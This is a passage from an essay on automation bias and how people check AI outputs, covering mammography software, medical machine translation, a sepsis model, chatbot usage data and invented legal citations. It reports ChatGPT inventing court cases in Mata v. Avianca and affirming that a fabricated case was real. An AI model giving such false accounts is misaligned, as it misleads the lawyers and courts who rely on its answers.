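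Inattention explains only some failures to catch a machine's errors. Jovchevski and colleagues separate "weak" automation bias, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a "strong" form, in which they know of it and defer to the machine anyway. They cite the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The operators had noticed that some displays were wrong but still acted on the system's classification of the aircraft as threats. A reminder to check would not have helped them, because they already had the evidence.

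### When better accuracy changes nothing

Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool makes errors in 5% of its outputs and a reviewer catches 90% of them. Out of 10,000 outputs, 500 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 450 and misses 50. The developers then improve the tool until only 1% of outputs are wrong. Because the reviewer now sees errors less often, he or she checks less carefully and catches only half of them. Out of 10,000 outputs, 100 are now wrong and the reviewer still misses 50, so the rate of uncaught errors remains 0.5%.

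The new arrangement may still be better, because the reviewer spends less time correcting and perhaps less time reading. But anyone who judged its safety by the tool's accuracy would think it was five times safer. If the reviewer's catch rate fell to 33%, the average in the 1993 experiment when the automation's reliability was constant, 67 errors would get through and the more accurate tool would do more harm than the less accurate one.

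The experiments make it plausible that people catch a smaller share of errors as a tool improves, but they don't establish how much smaller. In the 1993 study, the catch rate depended on whether the machine's reliability was steady, not on how high it was, and no group switched from a worse machine to a permanently better one. An improved tool might lower the catch rate because its errors are rarer, because it is more consistent, or because its remaining errors are harder to see.

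### When looking away is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that someone who checks a reliable machine less may be using their time well. Even a sensible supervisor who divides attention between several displays will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them goes wrong, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

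How often a person should check a tool's work depends on the cost of a check and the harm it prevents. Suppose a check costs $1 of someone's time and catches 90% of errors. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the check pays for itself when an uncaught error costs more than about $22. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, that threshold rises to about $111. A person who stops checking for $50 mistakes after the tool improves this much is therefore being sensible. If the organisation then uses the same tool where a mistake costs $20,000, each $1 check prevents an average loss of $180, and not checking becomes complacent even though the person's behaviour hasn't changed.

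By this standard, the 1993 participants have a partial defence. The experimenters had told them to focus on steering and fuel, and an unnoticed fault corrected itself after ten seconds, so missing one did no harm. Three findings weaken that defence. First, the people supervising the variable system had the same instructions and detected far more faults, with no significant loss on the other tasks, so closer monitoring seems to have had very little downside. Second, the people whose steady system missed seven faults in every block should have watched it more closely than those whose system missed two, but apparently they didn't. Third, when the experimenters switched off the automation for the last twenty minutes, the people used to a steady system improved but still did not catch up with those used to the variable one. Even a supervisor with good reason to trust a machine has to check it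 occasionally to find out whether it has changed.

No simulator can reproduce the stakes of real work. The students in the 1999 experiment risked nothing by following a bad instruction, and they might have checked more if mistakes had had consequences for them. The pilots' questionnaire answers suggest that knowing the right standard is not enough to make people follow it, but the pilots were also in a simulator.

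Somebody also has to set a standard that the checker can meet. Jovchevski and colleagues treat a failure to consult available evidence as negligence when it falls short of the attentiveness that a high-stakes job requires. They exclude mistakes that people make because their employer gives them an unreasonable workload. A hospital can't blame missed errors on a doctor's complacency if it allows the doctor twenty seconds to check a note that takes four minutes to read.

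### When an organisation lowers the standard

Organisations can drift in a similar way even when their staff are paying close attention. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. After a flight in 1981, engineers found damage to one of the rings. They analysed it and judged that the joint still had enough safety margin, so flights continued. Because the next flights returned safely, the engineers came to expect damage, and they compared worse damage with what they had already accepted. NASA launched Challenger on an unusually cold morning, and a joint failed.

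Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the accepted practice from which they make the next one. In Vaughan's account, the managers did not knowingly break the rules. Because they followed the procedures for reviewing risks and recorded their reasons, hardly anyone inside the organisation saw how far it had moved from the original standard. When an inattentive supervisor falls below a standard that still exists on paper, a colleague or an inspector can point that out, but at NASA the standard itself had changed, so an inspector comparing practice with the accepted rules would have found little wrong.

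When harm is rare, skipping a check without harm is weak evidence that the check is unnecessary. Suppose an office requires two people to read every document that a tool produces, but drops the second reader during a busy month and later drops the first. The tool is wrong in 1% of documents, and one wrong document in fifty leads to a complaint. After 1,000 unchecked documents, about ten will be wrong, but there is an 82% chance that the office will have received no complaints, and its managers may reasonably feel that the readers were never needed.

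## Medical imaging and translation move into costly uses, 1998 to 2026

Computers entered American breast screening as an aid to radiologists. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, approved the first such system, the ImageChecker, in June 1998. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, described a later version as a second reader that pointed out possible tumours after the radiologist had examined the images. The radiologist could ignore any of the marks.

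In theory, this made CAD's errors tolerable even in a use where mistakes can do serious harm. A false mark would only make the radiologist look again, and a missing mark would leave the radiologist no worse off than before. The benefit looked large in studies reported by Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, in which radiologists went from finding about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, was paying for CAD by 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using CAD on 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

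### How the marks changed radiologists' decisions

Computer-aided detection (CAD) performed much worse in ordinary clinics than early studies had suggested. Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 222,135 women at 43 American facilities, seven of which started using CAD in that period. At those seven, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. This meant 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists flagged, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, too few to tell whether the improvement was real or due to chance.

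A larger study of newer, digital mammograms found no improvement either. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it, and found no difference in sensitivity or specificity. Radiologists who had worked both ways caught a smaller share of cancers when they had the software, as *Computer-aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography* (England and Jiang, 2015) points out. By then CAD was costing the United States more than $400 million a year.

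A small test from 2003 helps explain the false alarms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms with and without CAD. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82% of the cases without cancer. With the marks in view, all 19 recalled more women for further tests. The share of cancers they flagged rose from 32% to 42%, but the share of healthy cases they flagged also rose, from 17% to 24%.

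In the test, that amounted to about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, which most people would accept. But a quarter of the test cases had cancer, compared with about one in 180 of the mammograms that Fenton and colleagues studied. If radiologists changed their decisions by the same amount in ordinary screening, there would be about 130 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. This figure is rough, because the test used cancers that earlier readers had passed over. Fenton and colleagues reached a similar estimate from their own data, of 157 extra recalls and 15 biopsies per extra cancer. They also estimated nearly 2,000 false marks for every true one, so although radiologists were free to ignore the false marks, they had to judge correctly nearly every time.

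Missing marks could also do harm. In the 2003 test, the software marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 cases that had one. This would not matter to radiologists who finished reading before looking at the marks, as the designers intended. Radiologists who took the absence of marks as a sign that there was no cancer would make an omission error, and would miss some cancers they would have found alone. That may be why the radiologists who read both with and without CAD did worse with it, although the researchers could not observe how they used the marks.

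### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond when software rates the whole case. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each mammogram was a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen these ratings themselves. The first ten were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

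| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally good when the AI rating was right, so checking only those cases would have suggested that experience made little difference. When the AI rating was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time. Seeing ten correct ratings first may have been enough to win the radiologists' trust, but all of them saw those ten, so the experiment didn't measure how much those ratings contributed. The percentages also don't carry over directly to a clinic, because a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would be unlikely to stay in use there, and because wrong ratings in the experiment harmed nobody.

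Experience protected readers more in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, and on some scans the AI pointed to one that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its false findings. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each group had only three readers, so the contrast with the mammogram experiment may be partly due to chance. Experts may also find it easier to reject a particular spot on a scan than to overrule a general rating.

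### A trial that counted the missed cancers

In many countries two radiologists read every mammogram, and there are not enough radiologists. This created a different job for the software, replacing some of the human checking. In the American studies, computer-aided detection (CAD) had been added to whatever reading the clinic already did. A randomised trial of the older technology, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, had already concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

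The strongest evidence for this new use comes from Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI gave each examination a risk score, which was used to determine whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious findings for them.

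Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity was 98.5% in both, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. According to ecancer, interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

The researchers' main measure of what screening missed was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The AI group had 1.55 per 1,000 women, 12% fewer than the 1.76 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more because the AI saved so much reading, and the upper end of the range fell just inside that limit.

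These rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other group, while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. So most of the additional cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and a two-year comparison can't distinguish the harmless cancers from those where early detection saves a life.

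Better software must explain part of the contrast with the American results, but the way the trial used the software may have mattered as much. The trial used the risk score to shift radiologists' time from the examinations least likely to show cancer to those most likely to show it, much as Chow's rule sent only scrawled cheques to a clerk. Unlike the cheque-reading machine, the AI never made the final decision, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The old CAD, by contrast, had marked almost every mammogram and did not reduce the number radiologists had to read.

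Automation bias may well have led some of the Swedish radiologists to make mistakes they would not have made alone. As with the students and their flight aid in Skitka's experiment, a tool can mislead people in the cases it gets wrong and still improve their results overall. The Swedish researchers could tell that the AI did more good than harm because they compared whole groups of women and then waited to see who developed cancer. Regulators had approved CAD after tests on selected images, and it spread to most American mammograms before anyone had comparable evidence.

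### Machine translation goes home with the patient

The scientists at Ispra who read raw machine translations could order a proper one when a paper mattered, but a patient leaving hospital has fewer options. Discharge instructions tell patients which medicines to take and which symptoms should bring them back, and patients act on them at home, often on the same day. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* that most American hospitals could reach an interpreter by telephone, but many had no quick way to get a written translation. Emergency staff used Google Translate instead, and in some hospitals it became the usual source of written translations.

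Hardly anyone could catch the translation tool's mistakes, because the doctor could not read the Armenian and the patient often could not read the English. Taira and colleagues asked 20 bilingual volunteers to explain what the translations of 20 common instructions meant. The translations kept the original meaning in 94% of cases in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 82% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. A doctor who had seen the tool do well in Spanish had little reason to expect it to fail almost half the time in Armenian.

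Some of the errors were obvious. One Armenian translation advised patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain, where the English recommended ibuprofen. A Chinese translation was more dangerous because it made sense. The English instructions were to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, because the patient's level was too high. "Coumadin" was translated as "soybean", so a patient could have followed the Chinese instructions and kept taking the blood thinner.

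Those volunteers judged short standard phrases. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) used 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families, divided into 148 sections. The AI was a Microsoft translation system, which the hospital's staff preferred to a language model because they feared hallucinations, or fluent text with no basis in the original. Professional translators scored the translations without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The table shows the share of sections with an error serious enough to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

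| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one translation, an instruction to check the position of a child's feeding tube before each meal referred to a "test tube". Professional translators' error rates were also high, so a hospital that insists on human translation still needs to check it. Human translation also often takes days, and a family that goes home without a translation may be worse off than one with a slightly faulty Spanish text, but probably not worse off than one with the Somali text.

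US rules under the Affordable Care Act require a qualified human translator to review machine translations when accuracy is essential. Such a review used to cancel out the savings from machine translation, as it did for Taum-Aviation, but it no longer has to. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025), professional linguists corrected translations by ChatGPT-4o, a language model, in an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. Linguists, doctors and family caregivers rated the overall quality of the corrected versions about as good as that of professional translations, or better. The uncorrected translations matched the professional ones in Spanish and Bengali, but in Armenian they scored 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the professional ones.

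The linguists did not always spend more time on worse drafts. Armenian and Somali were the model's two weakest languages. The linguists took 11.2 minutes to correct an Armenian text, almost as long as translating it from scratch, and the result scored higher than the professional translation. They took only 3.9 minutes to correct a Somali text, and the result was less complete and less fluent than the professional translation. They may have accepted too much of the Somali draft, though the study included too few texts and linguists to be sure. A hospital that recorded only that a linguist had reviewed each text would not have seen any difference between the two languages.

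### Newer models and easier tests

Evaluations of later language models are more encouraging, partly because they are less demanding. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, translate 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and then back into English. Software scored how close the meaning was to the original. Haitian Creole and Tagalog scored as well as Spanish, a great improvement on the pattern in earlier studies. But the leaflets were polished texts about cancer and vaccines, easier to translate than a doctor's hurried notes, and no bilingual person checked the translations for harmful errors.

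Automated translation scores can miss the errors that matter most. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study that compared automated scores with clinicians' judgments of Spanish translations. A translation that turned "take with food" into "do not take with food" could still get an acceptable score, because nearly all the words matched. The scores also often failed to reflect missing warnings about when to return to hospital.

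Human reviewers have usually seen too few translations to find rare errors. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found potentially harmful errors in the output of Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot but none in ChatGPT-4's. However, each tool produced only twelve translations, of four sets of instructions into three languages. If ChatGPT-4 made a harmful error in one translation out of five, it would still have a 7% chance of making none in twelve.

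Doctors are adopting AI translation without waiting for better evidence. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of American physicians were using it or planned to within a year, and adoption was faster than for any other use of AI in the survey. Brewster and colleagues suggest using AI translation unsupervised only for tasks such as scheduling appointments, and only in languages where it has passed strict tests. A wrong appointment time is inconvenient, but a phone call can correct it.

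### A sepsis alarm with no forgiving stage

Some tools start in uses that do not tolerate errors. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which sells electronic health record systems, offered hospitals a model to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model by the time researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021.

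*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. When a patient who developed sepsis was compared with one who didn't, the model gave the first patient a higher risk score 63% of the time, far below the rate Epic had reported. Random scores would achieve 50%. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, adds that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

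Epic disputed the findings, and part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the audits of medical notes, too, changing the standard changed the error rate. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to show when a patient became ill. A model can predict billing codes well and still do little to help a nurse decide which patient to see next.

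This model was not used for an easier task first, so carry-over from one can't explain how it spread. Hospitals may have trusted it because it came with a record system they already used, but the validation study did not examine their reasons. The study also did not measure how doctors responded to the alarms, so it can't show how many patients were harmed. The researchers tested the model on past hospital stays, and a hospital with similar records could have done the same before using the alarms in patient care.

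## Search and drafting spread first, and drafts reach the courts, 2021 to 2026

Successful AI rarely starts in a use as unforgiving as sepsis prediction, according to Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot. In his IEEE Spectrum essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2021), he wrote that nearly every successful deployment either has "a person somewhere in the loop" or does little harm when it fails. iRobot's Roomba, a cheap robot vacuum cleaner from 2002, could at worst miss a patch of floor. That same year, the company began sending robots to Afghanistan to help soldiers disable bombs. Soldiers supervised these robots because a mistake could kill someone.

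In the value formula, L is low when a failure does little harm, and a person in the loop is supposed to raise the catch rate, d. The experiments on supervised automation showed that a person can be present and still catch few errors. A third way to succeed under the formula is to have a very low error rate, as Taum-Meteo did with weather forecasts.

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks later restated the claim as "most" successful deployments having a person in the loop, who may simply be the person the AI is helping. That covers almost every chatbot, since somebody reads the answer, so a counterexample is hard to find. According to another of his laws, people who see an AI system do one task immediately guess how good it is at related tasks, and they usually guess far too high.

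In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes are serious. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they might commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because nobody can test a complex model in advance under all the conditions it will meet. They add that regulators often enforce this slow adoption.

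Narayanan and Kapoor's list shows that organisations were slow to adopt newer methods for these decisions, but not that they were slow to automate the decisions. An insurer might also prefer an old formula because it is easier to explain to a customer. And hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of a failure. Doctors' use of AI translation also fits the prediction poorly, because a doctor can open a translation tool in a browser without waiting for the kind of approval that mammography software needed. Regulation may slow products built for a serious purpose but do little to stop people from using a general-purpose tool for the same purpose.

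### What people use chatbots for

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by their main output. That output was an explanation in 17% of conversations, a document or report in 15%, and guidance in 11%. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth, excluding use of the coding agent Claude Code. In conversations about work, documents and reports came first at 20%, followed by explanations at 9% and email drafts at 7%.

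An earlier count gave coding a larger share. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* put it at 35% of use in February 2026, when Anthropic was classifying tasks rather than outputs. Asking why a program crashes is a coding task, but the output may be an explanation rather than code.

OpenAI's study of ChatGPT messages from mid-2025 found a similar concentration. Writing and looking for information each made up about 24% of messages, practical guidance a little more, and programming only 4%. Businesses had also started with tasks that tolerate errors fairly well. In a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2023–24, the common uses of AI included automated marketing, virtual assistants and the analysis of data or text.

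These shares fit Brooks's claim but test it only weakly, because the categories describe the output and not what depends on it. A "document" could be a birthday speech or a court filing. The Claude figures also don't include a share for consequential decisions. Some of these probably fall under "guidance", most of which is for personal use, and Anthropic found that medical questions and investment advice become more common at weekends. The person checking the answer is then a poor checker, because they asked when they didn't know the answer themselves. Readers of machine translation who knew the least French were in the same position.

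People also supervise the same kind of output differently in different products. In Anthropic's data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The Claude Code user may still read the finished post carefully, but has had about a dozen fewer chances to notice a problem along the way. Most of the overall difference in autonomy between the two products arose because people delegated more of the same task in Claude Code, not because they chose different tasks.

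### Whether cheap errors explain the pattern

Search and drafting tolerate errors, but any of several other advantages could also explain why they came first. Their inputs are already digital, the user sees the result within seconds, no regulator has to approve it, and language models are good at producing text.

Scientists' use of Claude helps somewhat to separate the explanations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions, of which 33.7% involved data analysis. The scientists surveyed thought that generating ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. If scientists mainly used AI where errors do little harm, one might expect them to use it most for ideas, since they can discard a bad idea in a minute, whereas a mistake in an analysis may end up in a published paper. Data analysis has digital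 inputs and suits the models' skills, which seems to explain its lead better. Another possible explanation is that scientists have plenty of ideas and too little time for analysis.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's published estimates of how often its researchers' coding agents succeeded without human help from August to mid-October 2026. The agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models.

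Researchers were evidently willing to delegate some work at which agents usually failed. That can make sense if failures are obvious. Suppose a researcher needs three hours to write a piece of code, or 15 minutes to describe it to an agent and test the result. At a 25% success rate, those 15 minutes save an average of 45. Delegating monitoring could be less worthwhile despite its higher success rate. If it saves 20 minutes per run, but every failure is a missed fault that wastes two hours of work, a 21% failure rate loses an average of about 25 minutes per run. These times are made up, and OpenAI's published rates don't measure how many failures went unnoticed.

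The tasks researchers delegated fit both explanations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agents' output in January. By August, technical help and monitoring of runs had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. A bad plan can waste months before anyone notices, so researchers had reason to do the planning themselves. They also thought agents were bad at it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment.

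Delegation and success rates also affect each other. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned. If people learn where an agent fails and stop giving it that work, its success rate will rise even if the agent hasn't improved. So the figures don't show whether researchers delegate tasks because mistakes would do little harm or because the agents usually succeed, and a sensible researcher would consider both. The Rundown AI reports that at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy the fix.

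### How often users check

Many people who use AI at work do not check what it produces. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. More than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In a survey by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content. These figures do not distinguish low-stakes uses, such as restaurant tips, from high-stakes ones, such as contracts, so some of the unchecked output may not have been worth checking.

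Ryser and colleagues also surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. About two-thirds of those who used language models had noticed hallucinations, but 49% said this had not changed their trust. Only 11% described adjusting their trust to the stakes, though the true share may be higher because this counts only people who happened to mention it. One respondent trusted the answers completely when errors were acceptable, but only 70–80% when the answers had to be right. People who trust an answer less may still not check it, and someone who is 75% confident in a drug dose should look it up every time.

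Even people who take checking seriously have limited time for it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate that non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. They must then decide which outputs to read in full, and they can't always tell from a draft where it will end up.

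### From a chatbot's answer to a court filing

The best-known draft that should not have reached a court was a legal brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in Manhattan. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight to New York in 2019. Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the claim because an international treaty gave passengers only two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit, and they needed earlier court decisions to support this.

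Steven Schwartz, who had practised law for about 30 years, did the research. His firm's database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT. He asked it for an argument that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, then for case law, and then for specific rulings. ChatGPT gave him cases, many of them invented, with names, courts, dates and quotations. Schwartz later told the judge that he had wrongly assumed ChatGPT was "a super search engine". A legal search engine may return an irrelevant case but doesn't normally invent one, so a lawyer who had used such databases for decades would have learned to check that a case was relevant without checking that it existed.

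Schwartz had a warning when he looked for one of the main cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, but he thought it might be unpublished or hard to obtain. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style and flow but didn't look up any of the cases, and he filed it on 1 March 2023.

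Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, couldn't find them either and ordered LoDuca to provide copies. In late April LoDuca filed texts for all but one of the cases. Schwartz had obtained these texts from ChatGPT. Castel's court then asked the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese*, and its clerk confirmed that the case did not exist. On 25 May, 12 weeks after the brief was filed, Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT.

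In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and told them to write to the judges ChatGPT had credited with the invented opinions. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his ruling that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. He was most troubled that the two had stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them, and he wrote that owning up in March would have made a great difference. Mata's claim failed anyway because it was filed too late.

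The firm had a second reader, LoDuca, but he reviewed the work as if a colleague had found the cases in a database of real ones. Nobody changed the review when the research moved to a chatbot.

### Counting invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations. The total was 2,334 in late November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks. Chatbots were the most common source of the errors, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

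The total is a minimum, because a case enters the database only if someone notices the invented citation, a judge mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. The total also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin recorded 376 cases in the third quarter of 2026. That would be one case per 266 filings if AI had helped with 100,000 filings in that time, and one per 26,600 if it had helped with ten million. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

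British case counts depend heavily on the definition used. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had listed 100 cases by October, including suspected as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that, a month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases from 2026 in the published judgments of England and Wales. The Bureau's count covered only one year but included problems other than invented citations.

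The trend is more informative than the total, provided that people keep noticing and reporting errors at the same rate. Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 by 23 November and will probably rise as he finds more decisions. Lawyers' use of AI seems to have grown over the same period. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used it at work, up from 80% a year before. Fewer invented cases and more use would mean a lower error rate per filing, and Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. But judges may also have stopped remarking on invented cases because they are no longer surprised by them.

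### The errors that a look-up misses

Courts are unusually good at catching invented citations. The opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes, the filing is usually on the public record, and any reader can use a citation to find the case. CourtListener, a free database run by Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, can check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its records. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers took only two weeks to find the invented citations, without knowing that the other side had used a chatbot.

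A look-up only establishes that a case exists. Hicks matches other kinds of mistake to the checks that can find them:

| Mistake in the draft | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation look-up |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Careful reading of the case |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision |
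| The brief gives up a point or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The checks further down the table generally take more time or knowledge, and the errors look more like ordinary legal writing. An opponent may catch a misread case but has no reason to point out a concession that helps their own side. The client, who bears the loss, may never know there was a better argument.

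Specialised legal tools reduced invented cases before they solved these other problems. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University, led by Varun Magesh, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. The tools search a database of real documents before they answer, but they still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4, the general-purpose model in the test. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it, so an answer that cited a real source could still count. Those products and models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

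In a newer test, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, had AI models write whole briefs based on real American cases. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, left out strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. Harvey knows the field but has a stake in the results. The test covers only drafts that no lawyer has corrected, so it can't show how many of the mistakes reach a judge.

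Some drafting errors involve no legal authority, so searching a database of cases will not catch them. Bot Mutiny describes an English police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, one that would achieve the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal later said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The mother could say whether the words were hers, and someone could compare the statement with the transcript, but a judge who saw only the finished statement would have had little reason to ask for either check.

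Outside court, a draft may have no opponent looking for its errors. Two companies signing a contract may both overlook a missing clause and might not notice until they disagree years later. Heirs often read a will closely only after the person who could have corrected it has died. A lack of scandals about AI-written contracts and wills is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy than a lack of invented cases in court would be.

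### Whether sanctions have changed behaviour

A fine shifts part of the loss from an uncaught error onto the person who decides how carefully to check. If looking up the citations in a brief takes $50 of a lawyer's time, a $5,000 fine makes checking worthwhile when the chance of being fined for an invented case is above 1%. But Schwartz thought that ChatGPT could not invent a case, so even a $500,000 fine would have given him no reason to check. Sanctions can still work through publicity, since a lawyer who has read about *Mata* knows that chatbots make cases up.

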